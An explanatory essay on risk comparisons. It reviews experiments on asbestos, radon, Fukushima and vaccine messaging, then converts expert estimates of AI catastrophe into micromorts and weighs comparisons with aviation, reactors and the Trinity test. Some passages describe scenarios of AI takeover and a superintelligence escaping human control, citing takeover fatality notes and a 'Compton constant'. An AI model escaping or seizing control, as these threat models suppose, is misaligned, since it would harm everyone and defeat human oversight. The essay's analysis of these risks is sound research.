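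The first group then saw the table too and answered again. Of the 30 jurors, 21 lowered their risk rating and none raised it. The average fell to 2.13. Yet only two jurors changed their verdict from guilty to not guilty. Some may have been reluctant to reverse a decision they had just made. Others may have thought that even a very small risk was unreasonable to impose on children.

The school's expert admitted that the risk might be very low, but argued that exposure could be much higher during repairs, that accepting one risk doesn't commit people to accepting a smaller one, and that the children had no choice. Slovic and colleagues found it remarkable that this reply offset the comparisons so easily, but the experiment can't show which part of the reply did so. A juror worried about repairs would give a higher rating even if they thought the comparison was fair. No group read the criticism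 without the table, so the criticism may simply have given jurors new reasons to worry.

### Later versions of the trial

*Stability and Inoculation of Risk Comparisons' Effects Under Conflict* (Johnson, 2002) repeated the trial with the same materials and questions. The comparisons and the criticism shifted opinion in the same directions as before, but much less, and changed only a minority of judgments. The participants averaged 52 years old and started with lower ratings of risk and guilt than the earlier jurors.

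In another version, the company's expert raised the likely objections first and dismissed them as wrong, irrelevant or unavoidable. The criticism that followed had little or no effect. This tactic would be useful to a company, but it doesn't make the comparison a better argument.

Jurors' existing beliefs mattered more than either the comparisons or the criticism. These included whether exposure to a carcinogen eventually leads to cancer and whether it is acceptable to impose small risks on people. A juror who thinks any exposure leads to cancer has little reason to care where asbestos appears in a table of probabilities.

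Johnson (2004), in *Varying Risk Comparison Elements*, gave 309 New Jersey residents further versions of the case. Concern about asbestos and beliefs about carcinogens explained 33% of the variation in how hazardous people judged it to be. Adding age, income, other personal characteristics and every feature of the comparisons raised this only to 36%. Among those features, only the number of kinds of harm in the table still made a significant difference. People who saw several, such as injuries and illnesses as well as deaths, reacted more negatively than people who saw only one.

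Johnson also asked whether the school should remove the asbestos for $3 million, which is closer to a real decision than asking whether the risk was reasonable. If removal protected 10,000 future students (an invented number), then at 0.23 deaths per million it would prevent 0.0023 deaths, at a cost of about $1.3 billion per death prevented. Slovic and colleagues also mention technical analyses in which the risk to the workers who remove asbestos is far higher than the risk to students. These are much better reasons to leave the asbestos in place than a comparison with the risk from peanut butter.

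### Position on a risk ladder

A radon level of 8 picocuries per liter is four-fifths of the way up a risk ladder that ends at 10, but only a fifth of the way up one that ends at 40.

In *High Risk or Low*, Sandman, Weinstein and Miller (1994) ran two experiments to test whether a risk seems more threatening when it appears higher on a chart. They asked New Jersey homeowners to imagine that their homes had a certain level of radon or asbestos, and gave them a brochure with a ladder showing exposure levels from low to high. Some found their level a quarter of the way up, and others found the same level three-quarters of the way up. The higher position made people feel significantly more threatened in both experiments, about as much as doubling the actual risk would have. It significantly affected their plans to reduce the exposure in only one of the experiments.

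Changing the units had no effect on the homeowners, who reacted the same way to 15 asbestos fibers per liter and 450 per cubic foot, roughly the same concentration. Bonner and Newell's students, by contrast, rated risks higher when they saw the larger yearly numbers. The homeowners may have been less sensitive to the size of the number because the brochure explained the risk.

A logarithmic scale can also make people suspicious. Freeman and colleagues showed chart designs for COVID-19 risk to members of the public and health professionals, and 21 of 29 interviewees found such a scale confusing or thought it represented the risks unfairly. One complained that a 12% risk had been "manipulated to look higher."

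### Comparison with normal background

In June 1993 the researchers who had tested the ladders ran a larger experiment with 1,402 homeowners in North and South Carolina. Each homeowner read an imaginary news story about radiation in local houses, followed by a test result for their own home. In one story the radiation was natural radon, at a level that gave 40 in 1,000 people lung cancer over a lifetime. In another the risk was only 1 in 100,000, and the radiation came from sand that had covered a nuclear waste site and that someone had illegally used in the houses' foundations. A third story had the same risk as the second, but the sand contained natural uranium and nobody had broken the law.

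Some homeowners got only the risk figure, and others got a figure ten times higher or lower. A third version left out the risk figure and compared the radiation with the average outdoor level. The radon was 20 times that level, and the radiation from nuclear waste was a two-hundredth of it. A fourth version gave the risk figure with a chart that combined a ladder, the risks of three diseases, some multiples of the background level, and the official level for taking action. The table shows how threatened people felt, on a scale from 4 to 23.

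| Information given | Radon | Nuclear waste | Natural uranium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk figure | 13.88 | 12.57 | 9.76 |
| Risk ten times higher (radon) or lower (waste) | 16.16 | 11.99 | not tested |
| Comparison with background | 16.45 | 10.94 | not tested |
| Risk figure and chart | 15.76 | 10.45 | 7.63 |

The radon was 4,000 times as dangerous as the nuclear waste, but people who saw only the risk figures felt almost equally threatened by the two. The difference was 1.3 points, which wasn't statistically significant. Among people who saw the comparison with background levels, the difference was 5.5 points. The comparison lowered the perceived threat from nuclear waste by 1.6 points, while cutting the stated risk tenfold lowered it by only 0.6. The comparison also raised the perceived threat from radon slightly more than a tenfold increase in the stated risk did.

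The comparison also affected what people said they would do about the nuclear waste. The researchers asked whether they would spend $300 or $3,000 to remove the risk, move away, or buy a house with the same level of radiation. Average willingness to act fell from 14.72 to 12.24 on a combined scale from 4 to 20. This is some evidence that a comparison can make people more willing to accept a risk. For radon, willingness to act increased, but by too little to be significant.

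By the experiment's figures, even the average outdoor level of 0.4 picocuries per liter carries a lifetime lung cancer risk of about 2 in 1,000. People who saw the comparison didn't learn this, and they would presumably have found an exposure of a two-hundredth of background just as reassuring if background had been ten times as deadly. The researchers acknowledged that such comparisons can mislead, and that they had not tested an added exposure equal to background, such as when a factory doubles its neighbors' exposure to a chemical. That case is harder to judge and closer to many of the disputes in which people appeal to nature.

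The chart worked about as well as the comparison with background, but it contained so many elements that nobody can tell which mattered. In an earlier test for a government booklet on radon, two of the researchers found virtually no difference between explanations with various comparisons and those with none.

### Anger and distrust

The nuclear waste and the natural uranium gave people the same dose and risk, but readers of the nuclear waste story felt about 2.8 points more threatened. The chart lowered perceived threat by 2.1 points for both stories, so it reassured the angrier nuclear waste readers just as much but left the gap unchanged. Nuclear waste readers who saw the chart still felt more threatened than uranium readers who saw only the risk figure.

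The comparison with background also reduced anger about the nuclear waste, from 3.46 to 2.75 on a five-point scale. Cutting the stated risk tenfold left anger at 3.42. Neither had much effect on people's distrust of the state official in the story.

The test results in the stories came from an independent university scientist, whom readers trusted. A manager facing angry neighbors is more like the distrusted official. The experiment suggests that having a trusted outsider measure the emissions and explain the result may help, but it doesn't show that the same comparison would reassure the neighbors if it came from the company.

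In *Agency Communication, Community Outrage, and Perception of Risk* (1993), Sandman, Miller and colleagues had already found in two experiments that people saw a greater risk when news stories described public meetings full of distrust and controversy. Over their whole series of experiments, such stories affected perceived risk more than a 10,000-fold difference in the risk itself did. The amount of technical information in the stories had no effect.

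Some of this extra worry may be reasonable. If an agency ignores people's questions, they have reason to doubt its measurements too. But distrust of the agency is a much weaker reason to doubt an independent scientist's measurement.

Whether a comparison with an official pollution limit reassures people also depends on trust. In another of Johnson's studies, about half of the people living near factories doubted that the government would set such limits properly. They then read about an industrial chemical in a source of drinking water, at a level just above or just below the health standard. They were very concerned at either level, even when treatment reduced the chemical to half the standard.

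### Understanding a risk without accepting it

Comparisons may help people understand a risk even when they don't make it more acceptable. Keller, Siegrist and Visschers (2009), in *Effect of Risk Ladder Format on Risk Perception*, showed 257 people a risk ladder for radon, with or without the equivalent risks from smoking. When the ladder included smoking, people with poor number skills and people with good ones could generally tell low, medium and high risks apart. Keller (2011), in *Using a Familiar Risk Comparison Within a Risk Ladder*, describes the comparison as especially helpful to people with poor number skills.

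A comparison can help people only if they look at it. In *How do people perceive graphical risk communication?* (2011), Hess, Visschers and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 47 people and found that they looked mainly at the risk the chart was about and less at the risks given for reference.

*Evaluation of Risk Perception and Risk-Comparison Information Regarding Dietary Radionuclides* (Murakami, Nakatani and Oki, 2016) reports the largest test of understanding, a survey of 9,249 people in Fukushima, Tokyo and Osaka nearly five years after the 2011 Fukushima nuclear plant accident. Everyone saw how much radiation people in their area were getting from radioactive cesium in food. In Fukushima this was 0.0016 mSv a year, about 1/1,300 of the natural dose in Japan. Some people saw only the dose, while others also saw one of 14 additions, such as a comparison with natural radiation, a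 flight to New York or smoking, or an estimate of the cancer risk.

All 14 additions made people more likely to say that they intuitively understood the risk, multiplying the odds by 1.9 to 3.1. The comparison with smoking had the largest effect, although it would fall in the lowest rank of the 1988 manual. But a plain estimate of the cancer risk, with no comparison, multiplied the odds by 2.25, the same as the comparison with natural radiation. Hardly anyone knows what 0.0016 mSv means, so almost any further information may have made the dose seem clearer.

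Feeling that they understood the risk didn't usually help people answer a question about it. Murakami and colleagues asked how the yearly risk from the cesium compared with the risk of dying in traffic, and offered five answers, of which the correct one was about a thousandth. Between 26% and 42% of people chose it, depending on where they lived and what they had read, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Only the version that gave both the cancer risk and the comparison with smoking significantly improved the answers.

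None of the additions significantly reduced the proportion of people who thought the risk was large, and two increased it. One of these gave the doses in other prefectures, and the other gave the cancer risk along with the risk from arsenic in rice and seaweed. The comparison with natural radiation raised the odds of accepting the risk by 16%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 3% lower to 39% higher. The cancer estimate with no comparison and a statement that studies had found no clear health effects below 100 mSv each significantly increased acceptance.

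Even these few effects may be partly due to chance. Murakami and colleagues tested 14 additions on five measures, not counting whether people felt that they understood, for a total of 70 results. Five were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce three or four.

Trust was more clearly linked to acceptance. People who trusted the central government had about twice the odds of accepting the risk. The researchers can't tell from the survey whether trust was the cause, because they could control only which comparison people saw.

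The Japanese participants seem to have been harder to reassure than the American homeowners, who felt considerably less threatened when told that the level was a two-hundredth of background. The Japanese were judging food they might actually eat, and experts had been using many of these comparisons since the accident, so people who found them convincing may already have changed their minds.

### Votes, vaccines and tap water

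Freudenburg and Rursch (1994), in *The Risks of “Putting the Numbers in Context”*, measured acceptance more directly by asking people how they would vote in a local referendum on a hazardous waste incinerator. A simple summary of the statistics modestly increased support, while a comparison with the risks of smoking slightly reduced it. The difference between the two messages was significant, so the statistics were more persuasive than the comparison. But the slight fall in support could be due to chance, so the comparison may not have turned people against the incinerator. Smoking is also an odd comparison to use for reassurance, since many people think of it as a danger to avoid.

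In a trial during the COVID-19 pandemic, one comparison slightly increased the share of people who said they would take a vaccine. Sudharsanan, Favaretti and colleagues (2022, *Effects of side-effect risk framing strategies on COVID-19 vaccine intentions*) told 8,998 people in the United States and Britain about an imaginary new vaccine that carried a very small risk of serious blood clots. Without a comparison, 65% said they would take it. Comparing the risk with that of dying in a motor vehicle accident raised this share by 2.4 percentage points, with a confidence interval from almost zero to 4.7. Comparing it with the risk of dying from COVID-19 raised the share by 0.8 points, which was not significant.

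The comparison with COVID-19 is more relevant to the decision, because the vaccine is supposed to prevent COVID-19, not car accidents. Sudharsanan and colleagues suggest that the driving comparison had a larger effect because people knew the risk of driving better. But the two effects differ by only 1.6 points, which could easily be chance, so the trial doesn't show that the driving comparison is more persuasive.

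Adding the label "very low risk" beside the number raised willingness to take the vaccine by 3 points, slightly more than either comparison did. People who saw both the label and the comparison with driving were 6.1 points more willing than people who saw neither.

Comparisons may also change people's views of a hazard's benefits. In Johnson's 2004 study of the ethylene oxide factory, which tested the claim that its risks "should be acceptable," comparisons did not significantly lower estimates of the factory's risk, but they did raise estimates of its benefits. Other researchers had predicted that information about low risks would have this effect. This could make people more willing to accept a factory, but for a poor reason, since a small risk is not evidence of a large benefit.

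People don't always act on comparisons even when they want them. Johnson sent customers of two New Jersey water utilities a mock report that used real data. A comparison with other utilities' water improved customers' opinion of their own, but a comparison with bottled water did not. Neither made them less concerned about safety or changed their plans to buy bottled water.

### Imaginary hazards and real decisions

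Johnson concluded from the New Jersey studies that comparisons have modest to weak effects on people's views of risks. This fairly describes most of the evidence on acceptance, but it understates the effect on perceived risk, given how strongly the American homeowners reacted to background levels. A small average effect can also matter. If the vaccine result held for 100 million adults, a sentence about driving would persuade 2.4 million more of them to take the vaccine. A shift of the same size would rarely be enough to win approval for an unpopular incinerator.

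These figures come mainly from people who spent a few minutes reading about a hazard they didn't face. In a real dispute, neighbors may argue about a plant for years and hear critics answer every comparison. The researchers who ran the homeowner experiment thought that an imaginary hazard probably weakens the effect of anger and strengthens the effect of explanations, but they had no evidence for this. If they are right, comparisons would do worse at a public meeting than they did in the experiment. But Johnson expects comparisons to work best when people hear them often and from several sources they trust, which an experiment with a single leaflet can't test.

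Another weakness is the reliance on stated intentions. Sudharsanan and colleagues cite two studies that found a strong link between people's intentions to get vaccinated and whether they later did, but accept that the effect on actual vaccinations could be smaller or absent. Some participants had also already been vaccinated and had to answer as if they had not been.

Radon testing would allow a more realistic experiment. A laboratory could add a comparison to half of the test results it sends out, chosen at random, and find out a year later how many homeowners in each group had work done to lower their radon levels. The researchers would need to analyze homes with high and low levels separately, because a good comparison should lead more people to act when levels are high without causing needless repairs when they are low.

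## Converting AI catastrophe probabilities into familiar units

People who estimate the danger from AI usually give a percentage for a decade or a century, while catalogs of everyday risks list deaths per year or per act. Converting between them is simple arithmetic, but finding out what event the percentage refers to is harder.

### What the estimates refer to

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic over concerns that AI could cause human extinction. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the surge of public attention that followed. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), publicly agreed with Coxon. Fortune (2026) reported Hubinger's personal estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone in the next ten years.

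This estimate is unusually easy to convert because it gives both an event and a period, but reports differ on whether it is conditional. Maxwell (2026) writes in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* that Hubinger considers current risks low. Maxwell also presents the 10% as the danger from future AI "without proper safeguards." The words Fortune quotes don't include this condition. If there were a 50% chance of having proper safeguards, and they removed all the danger, a 10% risk without them would be a 5% risk overall.

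Other well-known estimates are vaguer. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning AI pioneer, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% to 20%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, sees a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly." Axios gives no time period for either estimate, and the outcome Amodei describes might not kill everyone. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had just joined OpenAI's board, gave no number. He expects that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, they will permanently lose control of it, and then "most people could die."

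The most useful current survey is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. In May and June 2026 it asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert's answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves:

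| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (a capable assistant) | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid (matches or surpasses the best humans) | 1% | 5% | 10% |

To get an overall probability from these figures, we would need to know how likely rapid progress is. We can't get that from an earlier LEAP question about the scenarios, because panelists were predicting one another's views. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its description of the results after readers pointed this out.

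Some surveys use a much lower threshold. LEAP's median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. An event that killed 50 of the world's 8 billion people would amount to an average risk of 0.006 micromorts per person. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic results under business as usual. But it counts a loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe even if no one dies.

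Estimates of the chance of losing control of AI also have to be converted into chances of death, since micromorts count only deaths. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* guesses that if AI systems took over, there would be about a 25% chance that everyone would die, and that otherwise an average of about 35% of people would die. Any one person's chance of dying in a takeover is then 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about 51%. On those guesses, a 20% chance of takeover (an invented figure) would mean about a 10% chance of death for each person but only a 5% chance of extinction. The extinction could also take up to 300 years, and by then people alive now would have died anyway.

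### Ten percent in ten years

If the chance of extinction over the next ten years is 10% and the danger is the same every year, the annual probability q satisfies (1 − q)^10 = 0.9, so q is about 1.05%. That is about 10,500 micromorts a year, or 29 a day. The table repeats the calculation for smaller probabilities. The third column uses Wilson's 1979 figure of 1.4 cigarettes per micromort, and the last is for someone who would otherwise live exactly 40 more years.

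| Chance of death in ten years | Micromorts per year | Cigarettes a day with the same risk | Life expectancy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,500 | 40 | 3.5 to 4 years |
| 1% | 1,000 | 4 | 4 to 5 months |
| 0.1% | 100 | 0.4 | About 2 weeks |

The larger figures for lost life expectancy assume that the catastrophe happens immediately, and the smaller ones spread the risk over the decade. By Cohen's 1991 figures, smoking reduces a woman's life expectancy by 3.9 years, about as much as a 10% risk of extinction within ten years does for someone with 40 years left. ACSH also gives his figures for suicide (115 days) and fires (20 days), averaged over the population. The 1% extinction risk reduces life expectancy by slightly more than suicide does, and the 0.1% risk by slightly less than fires do.

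Spread evenly over ten years, a 10% risk of AI catastrophe is about 1% a year, or about 10,000 times the one-in-a-million annual risk that British regulators call broadly acceptable. A 0.1% risk over the same period is about 1 in 10,000 a year, which is still 100 times that level and just meets Britain's upper limit for the public.

The annual risk of 1.05% is also slightly higher than the US death rate from all causes, which was about 0.9% a year before COVID-19, so it would roughly double the average American's chance of dying in a given year. But most normal deaths occur in old age, and extinction would kill people of every age. The British data that Spiegelhalter used imply a normal risk of about 535 micromorts a year for people aged 25 to 34. The additional 10,500 micromorts would be about 20 times that risk, but only about a twentieth of the normal risk for people over 90.

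### Periods and one-time dangers

LEAP's median expert and Hubinger both gave estimates of about 10%, but these differ greatly when converted to micromorts. Spread evenly from mid-2026 to the end of 2100, LEAP's 10% chance of catastrophe comes to about 0.14% a year. That is about 1,400 micromorts a year for each person if the catastrophe killed everyone, or about 140 if it killed just over 10% of people. Hubinger's estimate is between 7 and 75 times as large in micromorts a year, and LEAP's applies only if progress is rapid.

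An annual rate also suggests a continuing danger, like that of driving. If a 1.05% risk continued for 40 years, the total chance of extinction would be 34%, and someone with 40 years left would lose more than seven years of life expectancy. But much of the danger from AI might come from a single event, such as the first attempt to build superintelligence, and the risk might fall to almost nothing if people survived it. The daily figure of 29 micromorts would then be badly misleading, because nearly all the risk would fall on a few days.

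Any estimate of AI catastrophe risk also includes a guess about how people will respond to the danger. A comment under a 2024 essay on AI forecasting points out that astronomers can work out how often asteroids would hit the Earth if nobody deflected them. AI has no equally clear baseline, because companies work on making it controllable as part of making it useful. Two experts could give different probabilities only because one expects governments to intervene and the other doesn't.

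### The spread between experts

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists named estimates of the probability of "doom" from AI, ranging from below 0.01%, for the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Definitions of "doom" vary, which accounts for some of the gap, but people who answer the same question also disagree greatly. In a Forecasting Research Institute study that brought together 22 people with opposing views, the concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the skeptical group put it at 0.12%.

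A speaker could choose figures from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to argue either that AI is safer than driving or that it is far more dangerous. The median AI expert in the tournament gave a 3% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100. A quarter of the experts gave 12% or more, and a quarter gave 0.25% or less. Spread over 78 years, the median comes to about 390 micromorts a year, and the middle half of the experts' estimates ranges from 32 to 1,640. The median superforecaster's estimate of 0.38% comes to 49.

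A single average can mislead when experts disagree widely. If nine experts say 0.1% and a tenth says 50%, the median is 0.1% and the mean is about 5%. The mean is better for estimating expected deaths if each expert is equally likely to be right, but here it depends almost entirely on one expert's estimate.

In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median probability given for extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" was 5%, and the mean was 16.2%. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized how the survey framed its questions. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that four versions of the question got similar answers, with a median of 5% for three of them and 10% for the other. This is decent evidence that the wording didn't create the result, though it doesn't show that the researchers were right. The answers also depend on who is asked. *Views on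 AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put an adapted version of the question to the audience at a Harvard event, and their median answer before the event was around 50%.

### Whether the numbers belong beside counted deaths

The strongest criticism of such conversions is that micromort estimates for driving are based on counted deaths, while those for AI are not. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that a figure like Hubinger's implies expertise, although nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a track record of predicting one.

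*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) develops this objection, arguing that a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic in only three ways. One is to count similar past cases, as car insurers do, but no past case resembles losing control of a superintelligence. Another is to derive the probability from a reliable theory. This works for asteroids, because scientists can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts and calculate how much energy would cause a global catastrophe. No comparable theory describes technical progress and how governments respond to it.

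That leaves the forecaster's own judgment, which others might trust because of a good track record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records can't help here. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never gives a figure below 1%. Showing reliably that the other is better would take about 100 million forecasts from each under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. Someone who habitually says 1% (10,000 micromorts) when the truth is one in a million (one micromort) could therefore go undetected.

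Their calculation assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answer the same ones, about 100,000 questions would be enough under either rule, because luck then affects both forecasters in much the same way. That is still far more than anyone could ask in practice, given that the 2022 tournament had 172.

Counting recorded deaths from AI wouldn't help either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that there are too few deaths to establish a good trend, and that any trend would describe current AI rather than the future systems people worry about.

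Forecasters can reply that an unreliable estimate isn't necessarily too high. Another comment under the essay makes this point by asking why governments should check that policies help if the risk is negligible but not if it is high. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who use high estimates to justify restricting freedom. That is a reasonable principle about restrictions, but it doesn't make the risk smaller. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, but that too is a judgment about an unprecedented event.

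Stating a probability can at least reveal a disagreement that people would miss if they used only words. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. They use this to show how differently people interpret the same number. But without the number, nobody would have noticed that her optimism allowed for such a large risk.

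Later results support some of the essay's points and count against others. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that accuracy on the 38 tournament questions with known answers by 2025 had almost no correlation with participants' views on long-term risk, so choosing the most accurate forecasters would not have settled whose extinction estimate to convert. Individual forecasters also did no better than a simple assumption that nothing would change.

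Narayanan and Kapoor had suggested that if people relied on any of these estimates, they should prefer the superforecasters' to the experts'. The results give little reason to do so, because the two groups were about equally accurate overall and superforecasters underestimated AI progress by more. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that level in 2025.

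Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasts of such milestones are more useful than forecasts of extinction. Narayanan also coauthored the paper that introduced LEAP, by Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025). In it, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave 30% or less and another quarter gave 81% or more, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Experts disagree widely about milestones too, but researchers can eventually check whose forecasts were better.

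LEAP's own experts put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 five times higher if progress is rapid, so news of faster progress should raise their overall estimates. Still, underestimating progress does not necessarily mean underestimating danger, since a capable system may also be well controlled.

More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. Humanity's survival until then will be weak evidence about who was right, because most forecasters gave extinction by that year a very low probability. If one forecaster had said 1% and another 0.01%, both would have expected humanity to survive.

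## What familiar risks show about accepting AI risk

Most people who compare AI with familiar hazards want to show that its risk is too high. They reverse the plant manager's argument that a risk smaller than an accepted one must be acceptable. A critic of AI companies, for example, argues that a risk larger than a rejected one must be unacceptable.

### The argument in reverse

Written out in full, the reversed argument also has four premises:

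1. AI carries a risk of size r.
2. The comparator, measured in the same way, has a size of at most r.
3. People reject the comparator.
4. Any risk at least as large as a rejected one is unacceptable.

Premise 4 is false as it stands, because it is an instance of Hansson's converse of the sheer size fallacy. Hardly anyone would board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing, yet a patient may choose an operation with a 10% chance of death if the disease would otherwise kill them within months. So the reversed argument also works only if the two risks come with similar benefits and alternatives.

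A very large gap between the two risks still matters. Suppose people rejected the familiar risk because its benefits weren't worth it. If they weigh risks and benefits in proportion, a risk 10,000 times as large would need benefits more than 10,000 times as large to be acceptable. AI might have such benefits, but anyone who claims it does has to argue for that, and not just point out that AI and planes are different.

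### Reactors and aircraft

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, compares AI with nuclear power in the interview *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025). He takes 1 in 10 million a year as the acceptable chance of a meltdown, sets the acceptable chance of extinction 10 to 100 times lower, and concludes that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow."

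That ratio implies that AI has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year, or about 10% over a century. Hubinger's estimate of 10% in ten years would make the ratio ten times as large.

Russell's limit for meltdowns is much stricter than the risk people have lived with. At least five reactor cores have melted, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of commercial operation, or about 1 in 4,000 a year. If we start from that rate and keep the rest of Russell's calculation, AI is only 40 to 400 times too dangerous. But Russell makes the limit for extinction only 100 times stricter than the limit for meltdowns, which favors AI companies. Extinction would kill 800,000 times as many people as a meltdown that killed 10,000, so a limit based on expected deaths would have to be far stricter. Russell's figure is therefore rough, but his conclusion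 doesn't depend on the strict limit for meltdowns.

Reactors and AI also differ in their alternatives. A country that rejects a dangerous reactor can get its electricity from other sources, but some of the benefits people hope for from AI may have no substitute.

Axios compares AI to aircraft, asking readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before takeoff that the next generation of planes has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing doesn't know how to make it safe. The analogy fits Hubinger's view quite well, since he considers current AI low-risk. A passenger who believed the head of safety could reasonably board today's plane and still want Boeing to hold off on the next one.

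In a more common version of the comparison, half the engineers who built the plane at the gate say it has a 10% chance of crashing. But in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer was 5% for most versions of the question. Comparing AI to a plane at the gate also implies that the danger comes from AI people already use.

Axios adds that almost nobody would tolerate such a risk from a drug, but that depends on the disease. Patients accept some very dangerous cancer treatments because the cancer is worse. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, compared the nuclear, food, drug and aviation industries and found that government agencies commonly set acceptable risk levels by weighing a technology's benefits against its harms.

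Noetel (2026) reports in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* that 94% of 933 Australians expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. He writes that forecasters put AI's risk at least 4,000 times higher than aviation's, equivalent to five Dreamliners crashing every day. The ratio seems to compare deaths per year. Commercial flights kill about 150 people a year, and 4,000 times that is 600,000. The superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100 comes to about 400,000 expected deaths a year, and a 2% chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity adds about 200,000.

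Road traffic kills about 1.2 million people a year worldwide. On the same estimate of AI risk, AI is 4,000 times as deadly as flying and half as deadly as road traffic. Aviation is a fair comparison because the respondents endorsed it as a standard, but the ratio depends as much on how safe flying is as on how dangerous AI is.

### Russian roulette, a taxi and consent

Russell warned that AI companies are playing Russian roulette with humanity (Fortune, 2026). One turn of the game carries about a 17% chance of death, which is within Hinton's range for extinction, so the comparison gets the size of the risk about right if Hinton's estimate is correct. But a roulette player gains nothing worth having, can put the gun down at any time, and endangers only one person.

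Russell himself believes that the chief executives of the main AI companies all want to stop, but that competitors would overtake any company that stopped alone and its investors would remove its chief executive. The available options therefore depend on who is deciding. Suppose a company's AI carries a 10% risk, and a less careful rival would otherwise build one with a 12% risk (both figures are invented). The company can argue that going ahead is its best option, but governments that could stop both companies have a better one. The 10% risk may therefore be acceptable as the company's choice but unacceptable as public policy.

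In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Häggström (2025) compares releasing a new AI model with jumping a rising drawbridge in a taxi. The driver offers to make the jump, which would save the passengers five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. For a passenger with 40 years left to live, that risk amounts to an average loss of 146 days of life, about 42,000 times the five minutes saved.

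Häggström points out that nobody has reliable probabilities for AI, that both the benefits and the harms could be vastly larger, and that the driver at least asks permission. He thinks all these differences call for more restraint with AI. The difference in scale doesn't clearly do so, because someone who wouldn't accept a 1% risk to gain five minutes might accept it to gain 20 more years of life. But his example is the release of a single model, GPT-5, and the benefit of releasing one model now rather than after another year of testing is much smaller than the benefits people hope for from AI as a whole.

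The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction from AI that a person would accept, and puts his own at 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately, because at 2% per release, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive after 35 releases.

Häggström wants collective consent to AI risk, through elections in which the risk is a central issue and voters are well informed. Like Hansson, he doesn't think every individual should have to consent. Such elections would be a big improvement on no consent at all, but one held in the United States, where many of the leading companies are, would leave out about 96% of the people at risk.

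### The Trinity test and the Compton constant

In 1942, physicists working on the atomic bomb worried that it might ignite the nitrogen in the air and end life on Earth. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reports Max Tegmark's demand that AI companies do safety calculations like those done before the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test of July 1945. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Tegmark and three of his students call the probability that a superintelligence escapes human control the "Compton constant", and Tegmark puts it at 90%.

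The name refers to Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the bomb project, who supposedly gave a figure for the risk of ignition. The novelist Pearl Buck reported the figure in a 1959 magazine article after interviewing Compton, but later accounts disagree about what it was. According to Nautilus, Buck wrote that Compton would go ahead only if the chance was below 3 in 1 million, which makes the number a limit rather than an estimate. Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, writes that Compton approved the test after calculating odds slightly below 1 in 3 million, and The Guardian gives the same version. Tegmark and his students, who call the story apocryphal, give 3 in 100,000. The highest of these figures is 90 times the lowest.

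Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical division, rejected the story. He told Horgan that he had worked on the problem in 1942 and found ignition "incredibly unlikely," that Emil Konopinski later did much better calculations, and that Compton had seen neither his work nor Konopinski's. After a 1975 article revived the story, Bethe wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there had been "no chance whatever" of igniting the atmosphere. He had earlier been a little more cautious in public, telling a Senate committee, according to Time, that ignition "seems extremely unlikely."

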